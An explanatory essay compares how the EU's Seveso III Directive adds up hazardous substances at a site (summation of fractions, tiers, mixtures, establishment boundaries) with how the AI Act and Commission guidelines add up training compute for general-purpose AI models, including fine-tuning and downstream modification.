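# Adding up hazardous substances and adding up training compute: the Seveso summation rule and the counting rules for modified AI models

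## Two kinds of threshold that require adding up

Some laws apply only above a stated quantity, such as the tonnes of a chemical on a site or the amount of computation used to build an artificial intelligence model. When the quantity comes in several parts, the law also needs a rule for adding them up. The European Union has two such rules. The Seveso III Directive, a 2012 law on preventing major industrial accidents, adds up the dangerous substances that a company keeps at one site. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds up the computation that developers put into a model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission, the EU's executive body, calculates the total for a model and who bears the duties when one company builds on another's model.

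Annex I of Seveso III, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012), sets thresholds of 10 tonnes for chlorine, 50 for anhydrous ammonia and 5 for boron trifluoride, all toxic gases. A warehouse with 4 tonnes of chlorine, 20 of ammonia and 2 of boron trifluoride holds 40 per cent of the threshold for each gas, so it would be out of scope if each gas were counted separately. Under Seveso III, however, the operator adds the three fractions, and the Directive applies because their sum, 1.2, is at least 1.

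In the AI case, a company might download a language model that another firm has published, train it further on its own data and sell the result in Europe. Suppose the first firm used slightly less computation than the threshold at which the AI Act's strictest duties begin, and the company's own training, though small by comparison, takes the total past it. One argument for adding the two amounts is that both went into the product on sale. An argument against is that different firms used them at different times, and the company may know little about what the first firm did.

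### What Seveso III regulates

The Directive is named after the Italian town where a chemical plant released dioxin in 1976. Its preamble lists Seveso, Bhopal, Schweizerhalle, Enschede and other places as evidence of how serious such accidents can be. According to the European Commission's *Seveso III Implementation Report* (2025), the law covers more than 11,000 industrial installations, including refineries, drug factories and food manufacturers, and the EU had fewer than 22 major accidents a year on average between 2019 and 2022. The law regulates establishments, meaning the whole location under an operator's control where dangerous substances are present. For each named substance, and for each broader hazard category such as flammable gases, Annex I normally gives two qualifying quantities in tonnes, one for each level of duty. A site that reaches only the smaller quantity is a lower-tier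 establishment, and one that reaches the larger is upper-tier. The quantities are 10 and 25 tonnes for chlorine, and 5 and 50 tonnes for hydrogen. If no single substance reaches its qualifying quantity, the operator applies the summation rule in Note 4 to the annex, which adds fractions as in the warehouse example above, separately for health, physical and environmental hazards.

According to the European Parliament's summary of the law, operators at both tiers must take all necessary measures to prevent major accidents and limit the consequences of any that happen. They must notify the authorities of the site and write a major-accident prevention policy. Upper-tier operators must also draw up an internal emergency plan and submit a safety report, which sets out the hazards and how the operator controls them. Upper-tier sites are also inspected more often, at least once a year rather than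 once every three years, according to *Control of major-accident hazards involving dangerous substances*, a page on Parltrack, a site that follows EU legislation. The warehouse in the example would need a prevention policy but no safety report, because its fractions add up to only 0.36 when calculated with the upper-tier quantities.

### What goes into training a model

A language model consists largely of numbers, called parameters or weights, often many billions of them. Training adjusts these numbers in small steps so that the model does better on example data, and each step takes a great deal of arithmetic. Training compute is the total amount of this arithmetic, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with a decimal point. The similar abbreviation FLOPS often stands for operations per second, which is a speed rather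 than an amount.

As a rule of thumb, training the common type of language model takes six operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or part of a word. A model with one billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^9 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute. The European Commission says it uses training compute because this one number reflects both the size of the model and the amount of data, though it concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do.

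Developers spend the computation at several stages:

- Pre-training is the long foundational run on a very large body of data, which builds the model's general capabilities.
- Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples, such as medical questions with good answers.
- In reinforcement learning the model makes attempts at a task, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes the better-rated kinds of attempt more likely. A good part of the computation can go into producing the attempts.
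- Synthetic data is training material that a model has generated. Producing it takes computation before any training on it begins.

Two other techniques draw on existing models. Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the parent or teacher, so that the student gains some of the parent's abilities without repeating the parent's training. Model merging combines the weights of several models into one, for instance by averaging them, with little or no further training. In both cases a developer can get a capable model using very little computation of its own, and it is then unclear how much of the earlier models' computation belongs in the total. The European Commission acknowledges that such techniques make it difficult to say where one model stops and another starts.

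### The AI Act's two levels

The AI Act's first set of duties falls on providers of general-purpose AI models, which are models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into many different products. The provider is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether for payment or for free.

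The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model contains no figure, so a small developer has no quick way to check whether it is a provider. The European Commission therefore uses an indicative criterion, which a model meets if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP (a one followed by 23 zeros) and can generate language, as text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose that number because developers use roughly that much compute to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large amount of data, and a recital to the Act mentions a billion parameters as a sign of generality. The rule of thumb above gives nearly the same result. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, an article on the guidelines, reported that the research organisation Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models that used this much compute and another 126 that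 possibly did.

The criterion can misclassify models in either direction. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech is above the figure but is not general-purpose. A model below the figure is general-purpose if, exceptionally, it handles a wide range of tasks well. The guidelines do not bind providers, since only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that the figure was still 10^23 at the end of July 2026, after a round of amendments to the Act, though it misdates the guidelines.

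According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider at this level must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give companies that build on the model the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. A provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Providers that release a model under a genuinely free and open-source licence can be exempt from the documentation duties and the need for a representative, but they must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the summary.

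The Act's other level, 10^25 FLOP, is a hundred times higher and is set in the Act itself. When a general-purpose AI model's cumulative training compute exceeds it, the Act presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Cumulative training compute here includes fine-tuning and the generation of non-public synthetic data as well as pre-training. A model with high-impact capabilities is classed as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, or a model with systemic risk for short.

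The provider of such a model must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers plan large training runs in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before pre-training starts, and they may have to notify it before the model is finished. The provider must then evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against cyberattack. The open-source exemptions do not apply to these models.

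A provider can contest the presumption by arguing that its model, though above 10^25 FLOP, is not among the most advanced. The provider carries the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission can also add a model that is below the threshold to the class on its own initiative. Seveso III gives an individual operator no comparable way to contest being covered. A warehouse that reaches a qualifying quantity is in scope, however well its owner runs it. Errors in the sum therefore matter somewhat differently in the two laws, because under the AI Act evidence about the model's capabilities can correct for a wrong or uninformative total.

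The 10^25 threshold may no longer pick out the most advanced models. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the threshold dated from 2023 and that tens of models would probably pass it within months. He also reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one. Raising the threshold would change how many models are in the class, but it would not settle which computation to add.

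The duties at both levels have applied since 2 August 2025, though providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now request documents, run evaluations, demand corrective steps and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. One set went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training content, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Every provider of a general-purpose AI model must publish that summary, so early enforcement has reached well beyond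 the few firms with the largest models.

### Four choices in an adding rule

A rule for adding up gas cylinders or training runs must specify what counts, the unit, the boundary and the time period. Any one of these choices can determine whether a given warehouse or model exceeds the threshold.

Under Seveso III, a substance counts if Annex I names it or if it belongs to one of the annex's hazard categories, whether it is a raw material, a finished product or a residue. The AI Act has no closed list of the computation that counts. One of its recitals covers activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", and the European Commission considers a complete list unfeasible because the techniques change too fast. A developer with an unusual method must therefore work out for itself whether the computation contributed to the model's capabilities.

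The total weight of the hazardous substances on a site is a poor measure of danger, because some are much more dangerous per tonne than others. The lower-tier qualifying quantity is 0.3 tonnes for phosgene, a gas used as a weapon in the First World War, and 500 tonnes for methanol. The operator therefore divides the amount of each substance by its qualifying quantity and adds up the fractions. The AI Act has no counterpart to the qualifying quantity for training compute, so an operation in pre-training and an operation in fine-tuning each add one FLOP to the total.

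Seveso III adds up substances within an establishment, which is a site with one operator. The AI Act adds up compute for a model, which can pass from one company to another and exist in many altered copies. Suppose that in the earlier example the first firm spent 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP and the company that trained the model further spent 2 × 10^24. The total is 1.05 × 10^25, just above the Act's threshold. But the second company is a downstream modifier, meaning that it modifies a general-purpose AI model without being the original provider or acting for it. Under the European Commission's one-third criterion, a downstream modifier becomes a provider if its modification compute (the training compute it spends on the modification) is more than a third of the original model's training compute. Here it is less than a quarter. The second company's training also doesn't count as the first firm's own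 further development of the model. On these indicative tests, neither firm has to notify the Commission of the total, but a single firm that had done both rounds of training would have to.

The two laws differ most in how their totals can change over time. Seveso III counts the largest amount present, or likely to be present, at any one moment, so an operator who permanently reduces the stock can move to the lower tier or leave the scope of the law, whereas cumulative training compute can only grow. The European Commission treats a model's lifecycle as starting with the large pre-training run and including all later development by the same provider, even after release. It tells providers who begin below 10^25 FLOP to keep monitoring their total throughout that lifecycle.

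## How Seveso adds different substances together

The summation rule in Note 4 is for sites where every substance on its own falls short of its qualifying quantity. As the European Parliament and Council wrote it, the Directive applies to such a site if

q1/Q1 + q2/Q2 + q3/Q3 + … ≥ 1

Each q is the largest amount of one substance likely to be present, in tonnes, and each Q is its qualifying quantity.

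Many substances have no entry in Annex I, so they take the Q of their hazard category. Category H2, for instance, covers substances that are acutely toxic but not in the most toxic class, and its quantities are 50 tonnes for the lower tier and 200 for the upper. If a site holds 20 tonnes of one H2 liquid and 15 tonnes of another, the fractions 20/50 and 15/50 add up to 35/50, which is what the operator would get by pooling the two liquids first. Within a category, then, the rule amounts to adding tonnes, and dividing by Q only matters when substances have different qualifying quantities.

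The operator calculates the sum separately for each tier. In *COMAH 2015*, a paper from the UK's Health and Safety Laboratory on the British version of the rules, Mallafrè Garcia, Fraser and Wilday (2015) start with the upper-tier quantities and use the lower-tier ones only if the first result is below 1. The sum can also move a site from the lower tier to the upper tier. A site with 12 tonnes of chlorine and 120 tonnes of an H2 liquid exceeds both lower-tier quantities, so it would be lower-tier without any adding. Neither amount reaches its upper-tier quantity (25 and 200 tonnes), but 12/25 + 120/200 = 1.08, so the site is upper-tier.

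A few very dangerous substances have only an upper-tier quantity. That quantity is 0.15 tonnes for methyl isocyanate, the gas that escaped at Bhopal. According to the Seveso Expert Group's *Directive 2012/18/EU (Seveso-III-Directive) Questions & Answers* (2018), the duties to notify and to write a safety report both begin at that quantity. The group advises the European Commission on applying the law, but its answers are not an official position. Note 4 doesn't specify how to count 0.1 tonnes of methyl isocyanate in the lower-tier sum, because the lower-tier column, which supplies the denominators, is blank for that substance.

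### Three sums for three kinds of hazard

A site is in scope if any one of its health, physical and environmental sums reaches 1, so a site that scores 0.9 in all three is out of scope.

| Sum | Categories that enter it |
|---|---|
| Health | H1 and H2 (acute toxicity) and H3 (serious damage to an organ after a single exposure) |
| Physical | P1 to P8: explosives; flammable gases, aerosols and liquids; oxidising substances; self-reactive substances and organic peroxides; liquids and solids that ignite in air |
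| Environmental | E1 and E2 (hazardous to aquatic life) |
| None | O1 to O3: substances that react violently with water, or give off flammable or toxic gas when they touch it |

The last row leaves a gap, because quantities of these substances are added together only within each category. The European Parliament and Council set the lower-tier quantities at 100 tonnes for O1, 100 for O2 and 50 for O3. If a site held 99, 99 and 49 tonnes, these substances would not bring it into scope, even though their fractions add up to almost 3.

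A substance that Annex I names individually, such as chlorine, counts in every sum that covers one of its hazards, and the operator always divides its tonnage by the quantity listed for that substance. Chlorine is toxic to people and to aquatic life. The Seveso Expert Group gave the example of x tonnes of chlorine, y tonnes of unnamed substances with the same toxicity and z tonnes of unnamed substances in category E1. The lower-tier sums are x/10 + y/50 for health and x/10 + z/100 for the environment. Dividing the chlorine by 50 as well would be wrong, because it has its own, stricter quantity of 10 tonnes.

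Methanol also counts in two sums, health and physical, because it is both toxic and flammable. Its own lower-tier quantity is 500 tonnes, so 100 tonnes of it add 0.2 to each sum. A substance that Annex I names only because it causes cancer enters no sum, since Note 4 does not list carcinogenicity among the hazards to be added. But the named carcinogens share a single entry in the annex, and the operator adds their tonnages within it. A site with more than 2 tonnes of them in total is upper-tier even if it has less than 2 tonnes of each.

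If an unnamed substance has several hazards in the same group, it counts once in that group, with the lowest quantities that apply. Mallafrè Garcia and colleagues give the example of a substance that is both an ordinary flammable liquid (5,000 and 50,000 tonnes) and self-reactive (50 and 200 tonnes). The operator uses 50 and 200 tonnes. If the substance is also toxic, it is counted in the health sum as well.

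The way an operator stores or processes a flammable liquid can change its category. Flammable liquids fall into P5c under ordinary conditions, into P5b at pressures or temperatures that may create a major-accident hazard, and into P5a when kept above their boiling point. The lower-tier and upper-tier thresholds are 5,000 and 50,000 tonnes for P5c, 50 and 200 tonnes for P5b, and 10 and 50 tonnes for P5a. The Seveso Expert Group considered a site with 5,000 tonnes of the solvent o-xylene in ordinary storage, 10 tonnes under elevated pressure and temperature, and 5 tonnes above the boiling point. It advised treating these as three different substances. The upper-tier sum is then 5,000/50,000 + 10/200 + 5/50 = 0.25, which is below 1, so the site is not upper-tier. It is lower-tier because its ordinary storage alone reaches 5,000 tonnes. If the P5a thresholds had applied to all the o-xylene, the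 site would have held about 100 times the upper-tier threshold.

### Mixtures and very small quantities

Under Note 2, a mixture counts as the pure substance only as long as it is concentrated enough to keep the same hazard classification. The operator then counts the weight of the whole mixture, not just that of the dangerous ingredient.

Counting the full weight of a mixture can exaggerate the danger. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2001)624* (2001), written for an earlier version of the law, discusses hydrazine, a carcinogen that water-treatment plants typically use in a 1 per cent solution. Without a special limit, any solution containing at least 0.1 per cent hydrazine would have counted as pure hydrazine. A hundred tonnes of the 1 per cent solution, which contains one tonne of hydrazine, would have counted as a hundred tonnes, against a qualifying quantity of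 half a tonne. The Commission therefore proposed counting solutions of the named carcinogens only at concentrations above 5 per cent, and Annex I still has that limit. For fireworks, the operator counts only the explosive content, if it is known.

A mixture that contains a named substance could be counted against either the quantity for that substance or the quantity for the mixture's hazard category, and the two can be far apart. Mallafrè Garcia and colleagues considered three options: using the named substance's quantity for the whole mixture, using it only above some concentration, or classifying the mixture by its own hazards and using the category quantities. They chose the last as the general rule, with an exception for standard industrial grades close to 100 per cent pure, because a trace of impurity should not stop a substance from being treated as named. Some entries also state their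 own concentration, such as 90 per cent or more for formaldehyde.

Under Note 3, operators can ignore a substance if the amount on site is no more than 2 per cent of the qualifying quantity and is kept where it cannot start a major accident elsewhere on the site. For chlorine, 2 per cent is 0.2 tonnes at the lower tier and 0.5 tonnes at the upper tier. A small cylinder next to a fuel tank still counts if its failure could cause a major accident at the tank.

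The Seveso Expert Group interpreted the exemption generously, allowing an operator to ignore a small isolated store even if the site has much more of the same substance elsewhere. The group did not say whether an operator could split a stock into many isolated stores and ignore them all. It also applied the 2 per cent test separately to each hazard. Thirty tonnes of a liquid that is both toxic (H2) and flammable (P5c) is 60 per cent of the lower-tier quantity for the first hazard and 0.6 per cent for the second, so if the location is suitable, the liquid counts only in the health sum. The exemption is only for deciding whether the law applies. An upper-tier operator must still mention the small stores in the safety report and explain why they present no major-accident hazard.

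### A worked example

Suppose a site holds 4 tonnes of chlorine, 30 tonnes of a toxic liquid in category H2 and 1,000 tonnes of a flammable liquid in category P5c, and that neither liquid has any other relevant hazard. *Annex I Dangerous Substances*, a copy of the annex, lists lower-tier and upper-tier qualifying quantities of 10 and 25 tonnes for chlorine, 50 and 200 for H2, and 5,000 and 50,000 for P5c. The site holds 40, 60 and 20 per cent of the respective lower-tier quantities. No substance reaches its own limit, so the operator has to apply the summation rule.

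| Sum | Lower tier | Upper tier |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 4/10 + 30/50 = 1.00 | 4/25 + 30/200 = 0.31 |
| Physical | 1,000/5,000 = 0.20 | 1,000/50,000 = 0.02 |
| Environmental | 4/10 = 0.40 | 4/25 = 0.16 |

The lower-tier health sum is exactly 1, which is enough for the toxic substances alone to make the site a lower-tier establishment.

The table follows Mallafrè Garcia and colleagues, who include chlorine in the health and environmental sums but not in the physical one. Leaving it out is open to some doubt, because chlorine can feed a fire much as oxygen does, and Annex I has a category for oxidising gases. If an operator's chlorine carried that classification, it would add 0.4 to the lower-tier physical sum, raising it to 0.6, and the site's status would stay the same.

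Because the total is exactly 1, a small change can take the site out of scope. If the operator keeps 29 tonnes of the toxic liquid instead of 30, the health sum falls to 0.98. The 2 per cent rule can have the same effect without anything leaving the site. If 0.2 of the 4 tonnes of chlorine is in an isolated cylinder that cannot start an accident elsewhere, the operator may leave it out, and 3.8/10 + 30/50 is again 0.98. If the operator used the category quantity for chlorine by mistake, they would get 4/50 + 30/50 = 0.68 and wrongly conclude that the law did not apply.

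Classification affects the result more than any of these. If regulators put the toxic liquid in H1, the most toxic category, its qualifying quantities would drop to 5 and 20 tonnes, and the 30 tonnes alone would make the site upper-tier. If they found that it was toxic only through the skin and only in acute toxicity category 3, it would fall outside the health categories and the health sum would be 0.4. In its 2010 proposal for Seveso III, the European Commission noted that reclassifying substances automatically changes which sites the law covers. An operator can therefore gain or lose duties without changing what it stores.

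The flammable liquid has been irrelevant so far, but heating a little of it would change that. If 9 of the 1,000 tonnes were above the boiling point, the lower-tier physical sum would be 9/10 + 991/5,000 = 1.10, and the liquid would bring the site into scope even without the chlorine. With 8 tonnes, the sum would be 0.998, just under 1.

### What adding fractions assumes

The rule adds fractions, so half of one substance's limit plus half of another's counts as one whole limit. This also sets a fixed exchange rate between substances. In the lower-tier health sum, a tonne of chlorine counts as much as five tonnes of an H2 liquid, however much of each the site holds.

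Adding the fractions would be well founded if every qualifying quantity stood for about the same amount of harm. Each fraction would then be a share of that harm, and the shares could be added as long as harm grew in proportion to the quantity and one accident could release all of it. The European Commission has cited a principle of "equivalence of harm" in explaining how a working group arrived at the quantities for carcinogens. There is also a practical reason to add the fractions, because otherwise a site could hold 90 per cent of the qualifying quantity for each of any number of toxic gases and have no duties, although its neighbours would face a much larger danger than from one tank of one gas at its qualifying quantity.

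The quantities depend on more than harm. In the carcinogen case, the principle would have given 5 and 20 tonnes, but the European Commission proposed 0.5 and 2 because the public was worried and the data were incomplete. Smeder's *Substances covered by Part 1, Annex I, of the Seveso II Directive*, a report from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, records why each named substance was given its quantities. Some of the reasons were technical. Chlorine's toxicity class would have given it 50 and 200 tonnes, but legislators set 10 and 25 because it is widely used and was involved in 11 per cent of the accidents reported to the EU's database up to 1993. Bromine was in a more toxic class than chlorine but got more lenient quantities, 20 and 100 tonnes, because experts thought it less likely to cause a major accident.

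Workload also influenced the quantities. Legislators raised those for arsenic pentoxide because the existing 0.5 tonnes would have covered too many sites. For petroleum products, a working group had recommended an upper-tier quantity of 5,000 tonnes, but the Commission proposed 25,000 after hearing concerns about the burden on industry and the authorities. A petrol depot's upper-tier fraction is therefore one-fifth of what it would have been under the working group's figure. Workload may be a sensible basis for deciding which depots should write a safety report, but the same quantity also determines how much a tonne of petrol counts in the sum relative to a tonne of any other substance, and workload is irrelevant to that comparison.

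Two toxic gases in the current annex show the problem. Liquefied hydrogen chloride has quantities of 25 tonnes for the lower tier and 250 tonnes for the upper tier, and anhydrous ammonia has 50 and 200. A tonne of hydrogen chloride therefore counts twice as much as a tonne of ammonia towards the lower tier, but only four-fifths as much towards the upper tier. It is hard to see how the relative danger of the two gases could reverse between tiers, so at least one of these ratios must reflect something other than danger.

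Annex I contains one set of conversion factors that comes from toxicology. Dioxins are related compounds with very different potencies, so the operator multiplies the mass of each by a factor before adding. The factor is 1 for TCDD, the dioxin released at Seveso, and 0.0003 for the weakest on the list, so about 3,300 kilograms of the weakest count as much as one kilogram of TCDD. Legislators updated the table when scientists revised the factors. The earlier version of the law had 0.001 for the weakest dioxin and 0.5 for another compound whose factor is now 1. Most other substances have no comparable table, so the qualifying quantity has to serve as both the limit and the weight.

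Another objection is that the sum ignores where substances are stored. Two half-full stores at opposite ends of a large site may never fail together, but they count the same as one full store. Smeder explains that the law rests on a substance's potential to cause a major accident, "supposed to be identical for the same quantity" wherever it is. Location affects the calculation only through the 2 per cent rule. The sum can also understate the danger, because it adds up each hazard group separately. Chlorine can ignite combustible materials and may explode when mixed with fuels. In the worked example, Note 4 would give the same three results whether the chlorine was stored beside 1,000 tonnes of flammable liquid or half a kilometre away.

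Smeder adds that the thresholds are meant to identify the sites the law should cover, and don't necessarily mark the smallest amount that could cause a major accident. I think this is the best defence of the summation rule, though a limited one.

A screening test only needs to be roughly right if a closer assessment follows it. Upper-tier sites get that assessment because, according to the Seveso Expert Group, the operator must evaluate the true hazard of each substance when drawing up the safety report. Errors in the sum stay uncorrected for lower-tier sites, whose operators write no such report, and for a site with a sum of 0.98, which has no duties under the Directive.

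### How the formula changed

The previous law, the European Union's *Council Directive 96/82/EC* (1996), known as Seveso II, already had a summation rule. The original version required a sum greater than 1, so the 1.00 in the worked example would not have been enough. It used one formula for both tiers and had only two groups of categories. One group covered explosive, oxidising and flammable substances, and the other covered substances toxic to people and substances dangerous for the environment. Substances that react with water were in neither group, so that gap dates back to at least 1996.

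The 1996 wording was also unclear about whether to add two named substances when no others were present, because it provided for adding a named substance to unnamed ones "having the same classification". The Seveso Expert Group's document still contains this question, about a company with 4 tonnes each of ethylene oxide and propylene oxide. The answer is that the company must add them. The lower-tier limit for each is 5 tonnes, so the sum is 1.6.

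In 2001 the European Commission proposed to rewrite the rule, which it said had caused many questions and misunderstandings. It also wanted to split the combined toxic and environmental sum in two. It argued that the hazards are dissimilar and that adding them together would bring an unreasonable number of sites under the directive, particularly as regulators were still classifying more substances.

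The second reason makes more sense alongside another part of the same proposal, which halved the lower-tier quantity for substances very toxic to aquatic life from 200 tonnes to 100. A site might have 30 tonnes of a toxic liquid, whose lower-tier quantity is 50 tonnes, and 50 tonnes of a substance very toxic to aquatic life. Under the 1996 rule, its sum was 30/50 + 50/200 = 0.85, so it was out of scope. With the new quantity and the old combined sum, the result would have been 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, which would have brought the site into scope. Splitting the sum by hazard gives 0.6 for the toxic liquid and 0.5 for the aquatic hazard, so the site stays out of scope.

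For some sites, the effect of splitting the sum outweighed that of the stricter quantity. If the site had 90 tonnes of the second substance instead of 50, it would have been in scope under the 1996 rule, at 0.6 + 0.45 = 1.05. Under the amended rule its separate sums are 0.6 and 0.9, both below 1, so it falls out of scope, although the amendment as a whole was meant to widen the law. Whether that is a mistake depends on how far one accepts that poisoning people and poisoning a river are different kinds of harm that should not be added together. The Commission's first reason is fair, but it is hard to reconcile with the physical sum, which still adds explosives to flammable liquids.

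The European Union's *Directive 2003/105/EC* (2003) enacted the new rule, with a formula for each tier, three sums and the test "greater than or equal to 1". Seveso III kept all of this in 2012, but the classification of substances changed. The old classes "toxic" and "very toxic" had no exact equivalents in the new EU system, which distinguishes between swallowing, breathing in and skin contact. Legislators also clarified that a substance with several hazards in one group takes the lowest quantity in that group. Mallafrè Garcia and colleagues expected the total number of British sites in scope to change little, although a larger number would move in or out. They also reported that people in industry found the sums confusing, even though the calculation was essentially the same as before.

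### Rules in the United States and China

American regulators mostly do not add substances together. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration's process-safety standard and the Environmental Protection Agency's accident-prevention rule set a separate threshold for each toxic chemical. Neither rule covers a plant that holds 40 per cent of the threshold for each of three toxic gases, just as Seveso would not have covered the warehouse at the start without Note 4. This approach needs no exchange rate between substances, so it avoids most of the objections above. Its weakness is that it does not account for the number of different substances on a site. A regulator can compensate by setting the individual thresholds low, but the rule then also covers plants that hold only a modest amount of one chemical.

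China's national standard for major hazard installations, GB 18218, goes further than Seveso. It uses a plain sum of fractions to decide whether an installation is a major hazard. To grade how serious the hazard is, it then multiplies each fraction by a factor for the substance, and the total by a factor for the number of people nearby. Two substances present at the same fraction of their limits can therefore count differently in the grading. With an invented factor of 2 for chlorine and 1 for the toxic liquid, the fractions of 0.4 and 0.6 in the worked example would still add up to 1.0 when deciding whether the installation is a major hazard, but to 1.4 when grading it, before the adjustment for people nearby.

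## What Seveso treats as one site

An operator uses the summation rule to add together the substances in one establishment, so the establishment's boundary determines which tanks belong in the same sum. Article 3 of the Seveso Directive defines an establishment as the "whole location" under one operator's control, which can contain any number of installations. An installation is a technical unit, such as a reactor or a tank farm, with the pipework, railway sidings, jetties and warehouses it needs to operate.

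Suppose a company keeps 4 tonnes of chlorine in a bleach plant, 4 in a water-treatment unit and 4 at a private siding, all on one site. The establishment holds 12 tonnes, so it exceeds the lower-tier quantity of 10 tonnes, even if the three units are unrelated.

A neighbour's stock does not count towards a company's sum. If three companies each ran one of the units on adjoining plots, each would have a sum of 0.4 and none would be in scope, although the same 12 tonnes would be in the same place. The first company could also leave the scope of the law by selling one unit and its plot, because it would then hold 8 tonnes and the buyer 4.

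Drawing the boundary around control makes sense because an operator can reduce its own stock, train its own staff and plan for its own emergencies, but usually can't do any of this for the tanks next door. However, the sum may not reflect the danger to people nearby, who face 12 tonnes of chlorine however many companies own it.

The operator is whoever operates or controls the establishment or an installation. Where national law provides for it, the operator can also be someone delegated decisive power over its technical functioning. Neither definition mentions who owns the goods. A warehouse company that controls its site must therefore add up all its customers' chemicals, and a manufacturer that sends drums to that warehouse removes them from its own total.

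The definitions are harder to apply to a chemical park, where one company may control the land and others the individual plants. The proposal for Seveso II in the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(1994)4* (1994) would have made all the operators of a shared establishment collectively responsible for complying. The article on operators' general duties in Seveso III has no such clause. Whether a park is one establishment or several therefore depends on who controls the location as a whole, and this can determine whether anyone there has duties.

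### The largest quantity at any one time

Seveso counts the largest quantity present or likely to be present at any one time, regardless of annual consumption. A depot that leaves 11 tonnes of chlorine untouched for years is in scope, but a waterworks that uses 200 tonnes a year is not if it never has more than 9 tonnes on site. If the waterworks normally reorders when it has 3 tonnes left, deliveries of 6 tonnes keep its peak at 9. Deliveries of 8 tonnes would raise the peak to 11 and bring the waterworks into scope, even if its annual use stayed the same.

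This suits a law about accidents, since a site can only release what it holds at the time. But an operator who keeps less in stock may need more deliveries. Some of the danger may then move to road and rail transport outside establishments, which the Directive excludes.

The Seveso Expert Group found no exemption for sites that exceed a threshold briefly, even for less than six months. It also noted that an operator whose stock temporarily falls below the threshold may prefer to keep complying, to avoid resubmitting its notification and safety report when the stock rises above it again.

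The words "likely to be present" leave more room for disagreement. According to the group, national practice varies, and authorities may go by anticipated quantities, storage capacity or permitted quantities. A company with a 12-tonne chlorine tank that it never intends to fill beyond 6 tonnes would be in scope if the authority goes by capacity, but not if it goes by anticipated quantity.

It is also unclear how to add substances that peak at different times. Suppose a plant has up to 8 tonnes of chlorine in winter and up to 40 tonnes of anhydrous ammonia in summer, but never both at once. If the operator adds the two maxima, the lower-tier health sum is 8/10 + 40/50 = 1.6. If it adds only what is present together, the sum never exceeds 0.8. The phrase "at any one time" could support either reading. In its advice on o-xylene, the group told operators to take the maximum amount in each storage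 location or place of use and then add, which suggests the stricter reading, adding the maxima.

Operators must tell the authority before they significantly increase or decrease a stock. The group thought a 10 per cent change might often be significant, and that a smaller one could be significant at sites with very large stocks.

An operator whose planned expansion makes its site upper-tier must submit the safety report before expanding. If the site becomes upper-tier for another reason, such as a new classification of a substance, the operator has two years to submit it. The difference seems fair, because an operator can choose when to expand but not when a regulator makes a decision.

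### What counts as present

"Presence" covers more than goods in storage. For example, the Seveso Expert Group has confirmed that solvents and waste count. Contaminated soil counts when a company stores or processes it on a site, but soil still in the ground does not bring a site into scope.

Under Article 3, presence also includes dangerous substances that could foreseeably form if a process, or storage, went out of control. For example, according to ARIA, the French government's database of industrial accidents, solid phosphorus pentasulphide forms hydrogen sulphide, a toxic gas, on contact with water. By the chemical equation, 7 tonnes of the solid would release about 5.4 tonnes of gas if all of it reacted, which is more than the lower-tier quantity of 5 tonnes for hydrogen sulphide. Whether the site is in scope on this ground depends on how much water could foreseeably reach the solid,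 so the operator has to consider a possible accident before it can work out whether the law applies.

Whether to count goods in transit can be contentious. The Directive excludes temporary storage directly related to transport, but only outside establishments. The Seveso Expert Group considered a warehouse with 20 tonnes of substances in the most toxic class, whose operator claimed that 16 tonnes were in transit. The group counted all 20, because the warehouse exists to store such goods and always holds that amount, even if the individual drums change. The qualifying quantities for this class are 5 tonnes for the lower tier and 20 for the upper, so counting only the remaining 4 tonnes would have taken the warehouse from upper-tier duties to none.

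The group treated aircraft differently. Kerosene in an airport's storage and distribution network counts towards the airport's total, but fuel in the tanks of planes on the ground does not, partly because each plane stays only for a limited time. This is hard to reconcile with the group's answer on the warehouse, since a busy airport, like the warehouse, always has some fuel in transit. The group's other reason, that Seveso does not cover aviation safety, is probably stronger.

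### From installations to establishments

The first Seveso law used a smaller unit. The Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive of 24 June 1982 on the major-accident hazards* (1982) covered operations in listed types of industrial installation, such as refineries and chemical plants that used particular processes. A separate annex covered storage elsewhere. The directive's quantities applied to each installation or, in some cases, to a group of installations belonging to the same manufacturer.

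A manufacturer had to add together the stocks of a substance at its installations if they were close enough for an accident at one to aggravate the hazards at another. It also had to add them "in any case" if the installations were less than approximately 500 metres apart. Each substance was totalled separately, without summing fractions of thresholds across substances. For example, the threshold for notifying chlorine in a processing installation was 50 tonnes. A manufacturer with three such installations of 20 tonnes each, all within 400 metres of one another, had 60 tonnes and had to notify. If they were all 600 metres apart, it had to add the stocks only if an accident at one could aggravate the hazards at another.

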